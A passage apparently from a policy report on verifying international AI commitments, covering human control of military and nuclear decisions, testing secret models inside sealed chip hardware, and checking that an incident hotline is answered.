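| Keep people involved in military decisions | Published policy and training manuals | Who or what made a particular decision |
| Keep people in control of nuclear use | Official statements | How the command system would work in a crisis |

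The promise on military decisions is the hardest to check. A targeting system can run on far fewer chips than Baker and colleagues consider, so counting chips in data centres would not help. Command logs might show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer had time to consider the target. Sharing the logs would also reveal how each army fights, and Coe and Vaynman find that governments refuse this kind of exposure.

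Testing models is more promising. Some AI chips can already run a program in a sealed part of their hardware, so an agreed test might be able to run on a secret model without either side seeing the other's code. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, so neither government is likely to trust this method with its best models yet.

Checking that someone answers the incident channel requires no new technology. The two governments could exchange test messages at random times and publish how quickly each side replied, without disclosing any incidents.
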